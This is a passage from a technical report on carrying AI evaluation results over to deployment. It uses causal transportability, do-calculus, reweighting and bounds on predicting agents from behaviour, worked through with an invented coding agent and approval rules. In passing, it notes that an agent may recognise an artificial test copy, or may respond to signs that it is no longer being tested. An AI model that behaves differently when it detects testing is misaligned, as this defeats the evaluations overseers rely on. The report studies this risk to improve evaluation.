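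Now suppose a lottery decides who goes to university, with a chance of one half. If the hiring system isn't told and continues to hire only graduates, the winners get 5 minus an average cost of 1.5, the losers get nothing, and the average worker gets 1.75. If the system is told about the lottery before it settles on a rule, a degree is no longer evidence about the worker. Hammond and colleagues calculate that the system's best rule is then to hire everybody, which gives the average worker 4.25. The difference comes entirely from whether the system was told about the lottery.

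An approval notice can lose its meaning in the same way. In the invented product's logs, 90% of sessions with approval involve risky tasks. An agent that can see the notice and was trained on such sessions may have learned to treat it as a sign of risk and double-check its commands. If the company makes approval compulsory, every session carries the notice, but only half involve risky tasks.

- With the present agent: approval rule → notice → agent's caution → unsafe action
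- After retraining: the same path, plus approval rule → what the agent learns about notices → agent's caution

At first the agent is careful everywhere, perhaps too careful to be useful for ordinary work. After retraining, it may ignore the notice because the notice no longer helps tell tasks apart. If the notice had been preventing one unsafe action in six, as in the earlier calculation, the rate would rise from 5.5% to 6.6% even if the reviewers worked just as well. Testing the present agent can't reveal this, however realistic the tasks.

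A deployment also involves users and reviewers, who may not all learn of a change at the same time. Hammond and colleagues mostly treat an intervention as visible to everyone or to no one. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to interventions that only some agents know about. It proves that every intervention is a combination of four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing the rule or mechanism behind a variable, adding a variable and removing one.

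If a company tells its users that reviewers will check one session in ten, but does not retrain the agent, the change is pre-policy for the users, who can adapt to it, and post-policy for the agent, whose policy was already fixed. A test with volunteers who have never heard of the rule would misrepresent how the users behave.

Calculating an answer from a causal game requires specifying how the agents choose their rules. Hammond and colleagues usually assume that each agent makes the best response to the others, though their framework also allows agents that respond less than optimally. Nobody can derive from theory how a language model will respond to another round of training, so for AI systems the framework is more useful for identifying missing tests than for computing a rate. The obvious missing test is to retrain a copy of the agent under the new rule and test that copy too.

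### The case for representative design

Brunswik proposed "representative design" as a remedy for artificial experiments. Psychologists took care to sample people, but chose by hand the situations they put them in. Brunswik wanted them to sample situations too, and to let conditions vary together as they normally do. Researchers would then separate the effects statistically, for example with partial correlation, which measures how two variables are related once the influence of others has been removed.

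Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) write in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* that researchers can either draw situations at random from the environment or construct ones that preserve its properties. Their review of studies of judgement and decision-making shows that the choice of design can affect the findings. A developer can likewise take tasks from real use, for instance by replaying recorded conversations to a new model, or write artificial ones with realistic features.

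A serious objection to the statistical half of Brunswik's proposal is that letting conditions vary together as they do in life brings back the confounders. An evaluator who lets users choose approval in a perfectly representative sample of sessions gets data with the same confounders as the logs, and partial correlation can't remove the influence of any that nobody measured.

The developer can do better by drawing tasks, tools and users from real use and randomising only approval. For conjoint experiments, De la Cuesta and colleagues similarly recommend drawing whole profiles from the population of interest. This requires knowing how often each combination of attributes occurs. Researchers who know only how common each attribute is can use a simpler design, but they must assume that no three or more attributes interact. That assumption could easily fail for a coding agent, for example if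 a command is dangerous only when a novice, a live database and a vague instruction come together.

Someone also has to decide which population the sample should represent. De la Cuesta and colleagues wanted a realistic population of candidates, but for many attributes they could find data only on people who had won, so they used the members of one Congress. A developer's logs are similarly limited because they come from customers of the previous product. The right target may be a population that doesn't exist yet, such as the customers the company expects after a price cut.

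Brunswik admitted in the preface that fully representative design would take research projects "of a magnitude hitherto unheard of" in experimental psychology, and he expected hybrids of the two approaches to become more common. Sampling is much easier for AI systems, since a developer can run thousands of recorded tasks overnight. But realistic tasks do not reproduce an overloaded reviewer or an agent that learns to ignore notices.

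### What hand-set tests do better

Natural sampling is a poor way to study rare disasters. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* points out that severe accidents are so rare that showing a difference in the safety of self-driving cars takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. To be 95% confident that the coding agent deletes a customer's database in fewer than one session in a million, the developer would need about 3 million representative sessions without a deletion.

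A hand-set test can get there faster by splitting the problem in two:

rate of deletions = rate of dangerous situations × chance of a deletion in such a situation

Suppose a search of the logs shows that in one of every 50,000 sessions, an agent with access to a live database receives an ambiguous instruction to "clean up". The evaluator recreates this situation 1,000 times in a disposable copy of the system, and the agent deletes the database in 50 of those runs. The estimated rate of deletion in deployment is 5% of one in 50,000, or one in a million sessions.

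The calculation's accuracy depends on how closely the constructed situation matches the real ones. If the copy looks artificial, the agent may recognise it as a test. Real users may phrase the instruction in ways the evaluator didn't think of, and deletions may happen in other ways. Still, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five can be more useful than a representative sample of 100,000 sessions, which would have about a 90% chance of containing no deletion.

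Setting conditions by hand is also the best way to find out what causes what. Eberhardt and Scheines list the advantages of such structural interventions: an unmeasured common cause can't explain the resulting correlation, the direction of the effect is clear, and the experimenter knows how the condition was distributed. Parametric interventions preserve the natural links, but they also preserve correlations from hidden common causes.

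The best choice therefore depends on what the developer already knows. Eberhardt and Scheines show that if there are no hidden common causes, a single experiment with parametric interventions on several variables at once can reveal the whole causal diagram. Structural interventions may need log₂(N) + 1 experiments for N variables, so eight variables may need four experiments. However, the single experiment requires more statistical tests and larger samples.

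A test may use an unrealistic combination of conditions on purpose. De la Cuesta and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes need profiles that are rare or absent in the real world, and mention a study of tax policies that no government could pass. Similarly, a developer may want to see what an agent does with full access and no supervision because no customer works that way yet. It would be a mistake to average the result of such a test with the others and present the average as a forecast.

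### Deriving test conditions from the place of use

Several of these failures come from not knowing how people will use the system. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to find out before designing the test. The process begins with interviews, workshops and documents from the organisation that will use the system, and produces a "Context Brief". The brief records who is involved, how the work is organised, what people want to know and which evidence could answer their questions. It also separates questions that can be tested on a computer from those that require observation at the workplace.

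Part of the process is writing down "linking mechanisms", the ways a system's behaviour could lead to real outcomes through the people who use it. The paper's example is a publicly owned rail operator that plans to use an AI tool to rank job applicants. The tool scores applicants, but it also determines which applications recruiters see first, and recruiters under time pressure may take the names at the top. A test of the scores alone would miss this. In the approval example, asking reviewers how many requests they can read in a day would have revealed the queue.

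*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) also makes context specification the first of six stages in a larger framework. The name stands for Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. After this first stage, evaluators design the test, run it with people who resemble the real users, analyse the results, explain them to decision-makers and continue monitoring after release. Each stage uses the output of the one before it, so every measurement can be traced back to someone's original concern.

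Schwartz and colleagues follow one such concern, that teachers and students might rely too much on a classroom chatbot, through the stages. The evaluators turn this concern into something they can observe, such as whether people check the chatbot's content less and leave more decisions to it. This takes far more work than running a benchmark. Schwartz and colleagues concede that many teams may not be able to assemble the necessary range of skills and test participants alone, and call for shared tools and support.

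These worked illustrations are the only evidence for either proposal. They make it plausible that the process would uncover a missing mechanism that staff already know about, such as time pressure. It is less likely to uncover one that nobody at the workplace can see, such as an agent's learned reaction to an approval notice. The illustrations also cannot show that tests designed this way predict deployed behaviour better than ordinary ones. Developers would have to record forecasts from both kinds of test before release and compare them with what happens afterwards.

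## When can a test result be carried over to deployment?

Suppose the company behind the invented coding agent has tested it on a set of tasks, half of them risky, and found that compulsory approval lowers the rate of unsafe actions by 5.5 percentage points. It now wants a forecast for a new customer that has a smaller share of risky tasks, staff who pay less attention to the agent, and servers that are set up differently. The company can correct for some of these differences with arithmetic, but others may make the test result useless for this customer until someone collects new data.

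In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) call an effect "transportable" if an analyst can compute it for a new setting from experiments in the old setting and passive observations in the new one. They complain that earlier work mostly listed "threats", or reasons why a result might not hold elsewhere, and rarely stated the conditions under which it would.

### Marking what differs

The method starts from a causal diagram that both settings share. For each variable whose mechanism might differ between them, the analyst adds a node, S, with an arrow to that variable. The result is called a selection diagram. A mechanism differs if the function that produces the variable from its causes has changed, or if its background influences have a different distribution. If a variable has no S node, the analyst assumes its mechanism is the same in both settings. If every variable has an S node,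 the analyst can't assume that any mechanism is the same, so no test result carries over.

Suppose for now that the customer differs from the test only in its work, of which 10% is risky:

- S → task type
- task type → approval → unsafe action, and task type → unsafe action

The diagram has no arrow from S to unsafe action, which means the company assumes that, for a given task type and approval setting, the agent takes unsafe actions exactly as often in the customer's deployment as in the test.

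Strictly speaking, approval also needs an S node, because a coin flip determined it in the test and staff decide it in deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim show that analysts can ignore such a node when predicting the effect of setting approval, since setting it overrides whatever normally determines it.

### Rewriting the effect

The company wants P\*(y | do(x)), where the asterisk marks probabilities in deployment. It has only test results and some facts about the customer, so it must rewrite this quantity in terms of those. The tool for this is the do-calculus, which Pearl developed in 1995. It consists of three rules:

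1. After an intervention on X, an analyst may drop an observation of Z if it gives no further information about Y.
2. An analyst may replace do(z), setting Z, with z, seeing Z, if Z's own effects are the only open connection between Z and Y.
3. An analyst may drop do(z) altogether if setting Z has no effect on Y.

Each condition has to hold given everything else the analyst has set or observed, and each rule also works in reverse. Analysts check the conditions by tracing paths in the diagram. Observing a variable blocks a path that runs through it, unless both of the path's arrows at that variable point into it. Such a path is already blocked, and observing the variable opens it.

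Deployment is the test with the S nodes switched to a different value, s\*, so P\*(y | do(x)) is the same as P(y | do(x), s\*). Pearl and Bareinboim proved that the effect is transportable if the three rules can rewrite this expression so that S appears only in terms without a do. This works because the company can estimate terms with S but no do by watching the customer, and terms with a do but no S from its own test. A term with both would require an experiment at the customer's site.

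For the customer with less risky work, with z for the type of task, the derivation takes three steps:

P(y | do(x), s\*) = Σ P(y | do(x), z, s\*) × P(z | do(x), s\*)

= Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x), s\*), by rule 1, because S affects unsafe actions only through the type of task

= Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | s\*), by rule 3, because approval does not affect which tasks arrive

The last term is the customer's own mix of tasks, which gives the simplest transport formula:

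P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

With 10% risky tasks, the rates are:

- approval always off: 2% × 0.9 + 20% × 0.1 = 3.8%
- approval always on: 1% × 0.9 + 10% × 0.1 = 1.9%

Approval therefore lowers this customer's rate by 1.9 points, about a third of the 5.5-point reduction in the test. Demographers have used the same weighting, called standardisation, for more than a century. The derivation adds the conditions under which the weighting is valid.

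Adjusting a test result for a variable that differs in deployment is not always valid. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers want to apply the result of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people have different language skills. Language skills don't change the treatment's effect, but they correlate with age, which does change it and was not recorded. The right correction therefore depends on why language skills differ between the two cities.

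The same mistake is possible with the coding agent. Suppose the company recorded only whether each request was long or short, not the type of task. In the test, users wrote long requests for 80% of risky tasks and 20% of ordinary ones, so approval lowered the rate by 8.2 points for long requests and 2.8 points for short ones. Half of the requests in the test were long, but only 26% of the customer's are. Weighting the two drops by the customer's mix of long and short requests gives an estimated drop of 4.2 points.

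This is wrong under either of two plausible explanations. If the customer's staff have the same writing habits but only 10% of their work is risky, the true drop is 1.9 points. If half of their work is risky and they write more briefly, the drop is 5.5 points. Request lengths are the same in both cases, so we can't tell which figure is right without knowing how the difference arose.

### When approval changes the variable that differs

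Now suppose that the customer has the same mix of tasks as the test, but its staff watch the agent less closely. People are more likely to watch when they have to approve actions, so watching is partly an effect of approval:

- approval → watching → unsafe action, and approval → unsafe action
- S → watching

The test gave these rates of unsafe action:

| | User not watching | User watching |
|---|---|---|
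| Approval off | 12% | 7% |
| Approval on | 9.5% | 4.5% |

In the test, users watched 20% of sessions without approval and 80% of sessions with it, which gives the averages of 11% and 5.5%. The customer's staff watch 10% of sessions without approval and 40% of sessions with it.

Rule 3 no longer applies, because approval does affect watching. But if nothing else influences both of them, rule 2 allows the company to replace "set approval" with "see approval" in the customer's data. The weights then depend on the approval setting:

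P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z | x)

This gives 11.5% without approval and 7.5% with it, a drop of 4 points. The simpler formula would use the overall share of watched sessions for both settings. If half of the customer's sessions have approval, that share is 25% and the calculated drop is only 2.5 points, because the formula doesn't account for approval making people watch.

If some unrecorded factor makes staff both turn approval on and watch more, rule 2 fails as well. The company would then need a randomised experiment at the customer's site to measure how approval affects watching.

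### When the behaviour itself differs

The customer may also write its own instructions for the agent and connect the agent to servers that the test did not include. The agent could then respond differently to the same task under the same approval setting, so the diagram needs an arrow from S to unsafe action.

If the customer already uses the agent with and without approval, and its logs record every confounder, the company can estimate the effect of approval by applying the adjustment formula to those logs. Pearl and Bareinboim call such effects "trivially transportable" because they can be estimated without the test. But the developer needs the forecast before release, when there are no logs of a new agent's behaviour.

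With a hidden confounder, even logs are not enough to determine the effect in deployment. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this with two artificial models that produce the same available data but have different effects. A version for the approval example has two kinds of user, in equal numbers, and nobody records which is which. Given the choice, one kind always turns approval on and the other never does. In the test, where a coin flip decides the setting, the agent acts unsafely whenever the setting goes against the user's habit. In the customer's logs, where all users follow their habit, every session contains an unsafe action.

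The customer's set-up may have reversed the agent's reaction, so that it now acts unsafely when the setting matches the habit. Or the set-up may make the agent act unsafely all the time. If the customer makes approval compulsory, the rate of unsafe behaviour will fall to 50% in the first case and stay at 100% in the second. We couldn't tell which explanation is right by collecting more data from the same test and logs.

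AI developers can often copy the customer's instructions and servers into the test, which removes the S node marking that difference between test and deployment. Medical researchers don't have this option, because they can't make Los Angeles match New York for the length of a trial. Copying works only for differences that the developer knows about and can reproduce.

### What the general algorithm decides

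An analyst may fail to find a derivation even when one exists. Bareinboim and Pearl's sID algorithm determines whether one exists. It splits the diagram into clusters of variables connected by hidden common causes. For each cluster, it checks whether the required quantity can come directly from the experiment or from observations in the new setting. If neither is possible, it stops and returns the part of the diagram that prevents a derivation, which contains a structure called an "s-hedge".

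The algorithm is complete, meaning that it finds a transport formula whenever one exists, so if it fails, the effect is not transportable. The three rules and ordinary probability theory are therefore enough to derive every such formula. A difference further upstream of the outcome can also prevent transport, as in one of Bareinboim and Pearl's diagrams, where no S node points to the outcome itself.

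These results assume nothing about the shape of the relationships between variables. Analysts who assume more, for example that two causes never interact, can transport more effects.

Investigators can also use a transport formula to see what they need to measure. Pearl and Bareinboim give a larger diagram whose formula omits two of the variables, so investigators need no data on them. For the coding agent, the simplest formula requires data on what share of the customer's tasks are risky, but not on how the customer's staff decide when to use approval.

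A developer can also combine several tests by drawing a selection diagram for each one and using only the mechanisms that test shares with deployment. Pearl objects that ordinary meta-analysis instead averages "apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". Suppose one test of the agent has realistic tasks but simulated reviewers, while another has real reviewers but artificial tasks. Together they may support a forecast that neither could support alone.

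### Reweighting and poor overlap

In practice, evaluators often apply the simplest formula by giving each test session a weight:

w(z) = P\*(z) / P(z)

For the customer with 10% risky work, each risky session gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each ordinary one gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. When there are too many combinations of features to count, evaluators can train a classifier to tell test cases from deployment cases and calculate the weights from its predictions.

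Unequal weights make the data less informative. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², summed over the test sessions. Here, 1,000 sessions have an effective sample size of about 610. The loss is much greater if deployment is mostly made up of cases that were rare in the test. The next table is for a customer whose work is half risky, and each row describes a different test of 1,000 sessions without approval.

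| Risky tasks in the test | Weight of each risky session | Effective sample size | Estimated rate without approval, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 | 11% ± 2 points |
| 10% | 5 | 360 | 11% ± 4 points |
| 1% | 50 | 40 | 11% ± 12 points |

The estimate in the bottom row depends almost entirely on ten risky sessions, and one more or one fewer unsafe action in them would change it by five points. A test with no risky sessions would violate positivity, and no weighting could correct for that.

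A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee good overlap. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used one language model configuration's responses to 4,961 prompts to estimate how other configurations would score. They gave more weight to responses that the configuration being estimated was more likely to produce. Evening out the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance.

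When configurations differed meaningfully from the original, only 19% to 49% of the recorded responses were typical of the new configuration. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated AI judge ranked 94% of pairs correctly. Running a new model on old prompts is cheap, so developers rarely need to guess its responses from another model's.

Reweighting the prompts is less ambitious. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an existing one. It assumes that, for a fixed model and scoring rule, average performance depends only on the distribution of prompts. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses a similar assumption to calculate scores for a deployment with a different mix of cases. In a selection diagram, both methods would have an S node only on the inputs.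 That is reasonable for two benchmarks that are run the same way, but a product with different tools or reviewers would need more S nodes.

When reweighting fails, it can be hard to tell why. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied AI judges that state how likely an answer is to be correct. They corrected these probabilities using labelled answers from one domain, such as mathematics, and applied the correction to another, such as coding. They list four possible reasons why a reweighted correction might fail:

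- the relationship between inputs and correctness has changed;
- the old data do not cover the new cases;
- the model used to estimate the weights is wrong;
- there are too few data.

Using artificial data with known answers, they traced the failure in their own experiments to the way their method represented the text.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee well-calibrated probabilities in a new domain from unlabelled data alone, unless it makes assumptions about how the domains are related. A correction fitted to just 16 labelled answers from the new domain did harm at a rate of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for one fitted to the old domain. Each domain had only 40 items, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a few labelled cases from deployment may well help more than an elaborate correction.

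### Explaining a gap after release

The same reasoning helps explain why a system behaves differently in use than it did in the test. Suppose the customer with 10% risky work uses the agent without approval. The rate in the test was 11%, the transport formula predicted 3.8%, and the actual rate is 5%. Of the overall change of −6 points, −7.2 comes from the different mix of tasks and +1.2 from a change in how the agent behaves on a given type of task.

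The split between behaviour and task mix depends on which we change first. Suppose the customer's set-up raised the rate for risky tasks from 20% to 32% and left ordinary tasks at 2%. If we change the behaviour first, while half of the tasks are still risky, the overall rate rises by 6 points to 17%, and changing the mix then lowers it by 12. If we change the mix first, the rate falls by 7.2 points, and the change in behaviour then adds only 1.2. Both calculations are correct, but the change in behaviour looks much more serious in the first. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) handles this with Shapley values, which average over all possible orders. Here they would attribute +3.6 points to behaviour and −9.6 to the mix.

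*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares a model's behaviour in two settings only on cases that are common in both, because there is little evidence about how the model would have behaved on other cases. It attributes the rest of the performance gap to the differences between each setting's own mix of cases and this shared mix.

In one of their experiments, a model that predicted from census data whether people had jobs was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, but 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a changed relationship between people's characteristics and employment. The researchers had deliberately left out education, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. A new model that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland. So an apparent change in a relationship may only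 mean that an unrecorded feature has become more or less common.

An average can also hide differences between subgroups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether any sizeable subgroup has suffered a large loss in performance, then looks for a few variables that could explain it. The method does not require a causal diagram. The paper applies it to a model that predicts hospital readmission, which was moved from an academic hospital to one serving mainly disadvantaged patients. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients.

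The researchers mainly suspected the number of emergency visits, and found that the two hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. Once they corrected this, changes in the mix of patients no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. No theory would have predicted such a mundane fault, and finding it required data from the new hospital.

### Can anyone draw the diagram for a language model?

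The theory relies on the analyst to say where the two settings differ, which Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one of them. For a language model, nobody can list the differences with confidence. In the approval example, the single variable "unsafe action" stands for the whole agent. If the analyst puts an S node on that variable, they usually cannot transport any result before release. Leaving the node out means assuming that the agent does not respond to any feature of the deployment that the diagram omits, including any sign that it is no longer in a test.

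Some evidence supports this worry. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that natural changes in what users ask are associated with worse performance after deployment. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs does not help, because this does not justify using that distribution as a model of how people will use the system.

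Developers who use a test result to justify a release are already assuming that certain mechanisms stay the same, even if they don't draw a diagram showing which ones. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because a stated assumption attracts criticism. *From More to Better* (2026) similarly asks organisations that simulate users with AI to state the assumptions that connect the simulation to real people.

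Results from deployment can also show that a stated assumption is false. If the customer differs from the test only in its mix of tasks, the agent should act unsafely in about 20 of its first 1,000 ordinary sessions without approval. If it does so in 40, the diagram is wrong. This check is weak for very rare behaviours. If the company can only put a limit on how much a mechanism differs, it can still calculate a range.

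Few researchers have yet applied this theory to AI evaluation. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes causal methods in general as underrepresented in the development of language models. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that researchers who study the inner workings of models have largely not adopted the tools of transportability. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) states the assumption needed to apply a finding from one training setup to another, such as from a small model to a large one, but this falls well short of forecasting deployed behaviour.

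Landesberg and Narayan's work on AI judges comes closest. Their diagram marks where the relationship between a judge's score and the true quality of a response might change from one configuration to another. They fitted a correction for one configuration and checked it on a small sample of accurately labelled responses from each of the others. The correction held for three configurations, including one with a different prompt. It failed for one they designed to be unhelpful, whose responses were on average 0.31 worse than predicted.

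The check cannot detect errors that cancel out on average. The "accurate" labels came from another AI model, GPT-5, rather than from users. The check also requires responses from the configuration in question. A developer can generate these before release but cannot observe what real users will do with them.

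## How much can behaviour in tests reveal if the model's inner workings are unknown?

An analyst using a transport formula has to say which mechanisms stay the same between test and deployment. With a language model, the mechanism most in doubt is the agent itself. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much a developer can predict without knowing the agent's inner workings. They assume that the agent has some model of the world and chooses the best action according to that model, and that the developer has recorded the agent's actions and their results. From these records, the researchers work out which decisions the agent might still make in an environment where it hasn't been tested.

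### What the developer assumes

The agent's "world model" is a structural causal model of its environment. It includes what the agent observes, the decision it makes and a utility Y between 0 and 1, such as the reward in training. A "belief" is any probability that follows from this model. Bellot and colleagues claim only that an AI system acts as if it had such a model, not that it literally contains one.

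An agent is "grounded" in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for the outcomes of each decision it could make there. An agent that learned by trial and error in that environment is plausibly grounded in it. But a grounded agent can still be wrong about why its decisions have those outcomes, and the error may show only when something other than its decisions changes.

Suppose the environment changes in some way σ that the agent knows about. The "preference gap" between two decisions d and d\* is the difference in the utility that the agent expects from them:

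Δ = E[Y | do(σ, d), c] − E[Y | do(σ, d\*), c]

Here c is what the agent observes about the case, and both expectations come from the agent's world model. If Δ is positive, the agent prefers d to d\*.

The developer doesn't know the agent's world model, so it calculates the smallest gap possible under any world model that fits the data. If that gap is above zero, the agent will not choose d\*. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" if the developer can exclude at least one decision in this way, and "strongly predictable" if it can exclude all but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the excluded decisions include all the dangerous ones.

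### Two world models that fit the same data

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure (level 0 or 1) and on an unrecorded background factor, such as attitude to health, that divides patients into five equally common types. The AI is grounded, so it knows how often patients recover on each treatment.

The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Two world models, A and B, make the same predictions about everything in the test but different predictions about these patients. Each cell below shows whether a patient recovers on treatment 0, followed by whether the same patient recovers on treatment 1.

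| Type of patient | Usual blood pressure | In the test | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | Level 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | Level 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Recovery rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

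Types 1 and 4 are at level 1 even without the drug, so it doesn't affect them and both models have to agree about them. The other three types were never at level 1 in the test, so the data don't constrain what a model predicts for them at that level. An AI with either model picks treatment 1 in the test. With the second drug, an AI with model A still picks treatment 1, but an AI with model B switches to treatment 0. Testing more patients of the same kind would not show which model the AI has.

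Results from the patients who were at level 1 in the test don't reliably show what will happen when the drug sets the level to 1. They seem to favour model A, because all of these patients recovered on treatment 1 and half of them on treatment 0, but the test only observed their level.

The example illustrates a general result about Pearl's ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. Each rung determines the ones below it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that observation is the special case of an intervention that sets nothing. The reverse almost never holds. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the "causal hierarchy theorem", proved by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, which states that for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine what would happen under interventions.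 The medical test intervenes on the treatments but only observes blood pressure, so it does not determine the effect of setting blood pressure.

### How far the data narrow the range

Data that cannot determine a quantity exactly can still narrow its possible values. Bellot and colleagues trace this idea to work by James Robins and Charles Manski around 1990, which derived ranges for causal effects without assuming that analysts had measured every confounder. The range given earlier in this report, 7 to 107 harmful commands for a classifier that would replace human reviewers, comes from similar reasoning.

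For the medical AI, the calculation takes two steps. On treatment 1, 40% of all patients were at level 1 and recovered. The 60% who were at level 0 might all recover at level 1, or none of them might, so the recovery rate with the second drug lies between 0.4 and 1. On treatment 0, 20% were at level 1 and recovered, so the rate lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Taking the worst case for one treatment and the best case for the other gives:

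- smallest gap in favour of treatment 1: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4
- smallest gap in favour of treatment 0: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

Neither number is above zero, so the developer can't exclude either treatment. The data still help, because without them both numbers would be −1. No other calculation from the same data could improve on −0.4, because model B fits the data and its gap is exactly −0.4.

The paper's first theorem generalises this to any deployment that fixes a condition at some value z. When success is all or nothing and the agent has no further information about the case, the developer can exclude d\* if and only if some other decision d satisfies:

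P_d(z, Y = 1) − [P_d\*(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d\*(z)] > 0

P_d stands for the probabilities in the test when the agent takes decision d. The first term is the lowest success rate d could have in deployment, and the bracket is the highest d\* could have. The data must include every decision in every kind of situation, which is a form of positivity.

The condition is easier to read if the decision does not influence z. Let p be the share of test cases in which the condition had the value z, and g the amount by which d's success rate exceeded d\*'s in those cases. The developer can then exclude d\* if

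g × p > 1 − p

Since g is at most 1, this is possible only if the condition had the value z in more than half of the test cases. For the medical AI, that share was 40%, so no pattern of recoveries could have ruled out a treatment.

Suppose a coding agent can delete files with or without first backing them up. In a trial, users switched approval off in 90% of sessions. In those sessions, the agent earned its reward 95% of the time when it made a backup and 60% when it did not, so g = 0.35 and p = 0.9. Their product is 0.315, which is above the required 0.1, so an agent that maximises this reward will not delete files without a backup for the next customer, who will switch approval off in every session. If trial users had switched approval off in only 70% of sessions, the product would be 0.245, below the required 0.3, and the developer could not rule out either behaviour.

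Exclusion is harder when the agent knows more about the case. If it can tell what type of task it has, only test sessions of that type count on the left-hand side, while the right-hand side stays the same. For a type that makes up a tenth of all sessions, the left-hand side is 0.35 × 0.09, or about 0.03, which is less than the 0.1 on the right. A developer could therefore predict what the agent does when it knows nothing about the task, but not what it does in a rare type of task, which may be the dangerous one.

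### Data from several environments

The second theorem covers agents grounded in more than one environment. Suppose the new customer will switch approval off and connect the agent to a live server. Both conditions held in 60% of the trial sessions, and in those sessions backups raised the success rate by 50 percentage points. The product of these figures, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, is below the required 0.4.

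The developer then runs a second test with approval switched off in every session and a live server in 80% of them. If backups have the same advantage in this test, then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which exceeds 0.2, so the developer can rule out immediate deletion. In general, the developer can take the worst case for one decision from the environment that gives the highest figure, and the best case for the other decision from the environment that gives the lowest.

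Setting conditions by hand has another advantage. Bellot and colleagues prove that if someone fixes part of what deployment will fix, the altered environment is at least as informative as the original. A developer that fixes both conditions in a test can see what the agent does and needs no bounds. If no test has ever contained a condition, then p = 0, the smallest possible gap is −1, and the data rule nothing out.

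### When nobody knows what the change will be

Developers often know that something will be different without knowing how. A hospital in another region will have patients with different blood pressure, but the developers may not know why. The third theorem shows that if an agent learns only that the mechanism behind some variable has changed, the developer can't rule out any decision the agent might make, whatever the data.

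For example, the agent may take the change to mean that every patient moves to the other level of blood pressure. The test outcomes then don't carry over, because nobody has observed these patients at their new levels. In one compatible world model, everyone recovers on treatment 0 and nobody does on treatment 1, and in another the opposite happens. The gap can be anything from −1 to 1.

The fourth theorem adds data on the new inputs. Suppose the hospital serves older patients, 90% of whom are at level 1, compared with 40% in the test, and the developer gives the agent this figure. For patients at level 1, the reasoning is as follows:

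- No patient at level 1 failed on treatment 1 in the test, but the 60% who were at level 0 might. Failures at level 1 can therefore make up at most 60% of all new patients. Since 90% are at level 1, at least 30% of all patients must recover there, which is a third of those at level 1.
- On treatment 0, at most 20% + 60% = 80% of all patients can be at level 1 and recover, which is 89% of those at level 1.

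The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore 0.33 − 0.89, or about −0.56 (Bellot and colleagues give −0.55). This improves on −1 but does not exclude treatment 0. For the smallest gap in favour of treatment 0, their formula gives −1.

Unlike the first two theorems, this one can fail to rule out something that could be ruled out, because its bounds are not always the tightest possible. In the second direction, for instance, the formula allows a recovery rate above 100% for treatment 1. Capping the rate at 100% raises the bound from −1 to −0.89.

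The result seems weaker than the transport formula, which would give an exact answer for a new mix of patients. But the formula relies on a diagram in which the analyst has ruled out hidden common causes of blood pressure and recovery. Here the diagram is inside the agent, and the developer has not ruled out any hidden common causes.

Behaviour cannot reveal some of an agent's beliefs, even in the environment where it was tested. Under one definition, a decision is fair only if the person would have had the same expected utility had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that no behaviour can show whether a decision is fair in this sense according to the agent's own world model. Behaviour reveals more about harm, which they define as a patient doing worse than they would have on the alternative treatment. In the medical example, the AI's own estimate of how often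 treatment 1 harms a patient compared with treatment 0 must lie between 0 and 0.4.

### Relaxing the assumptions

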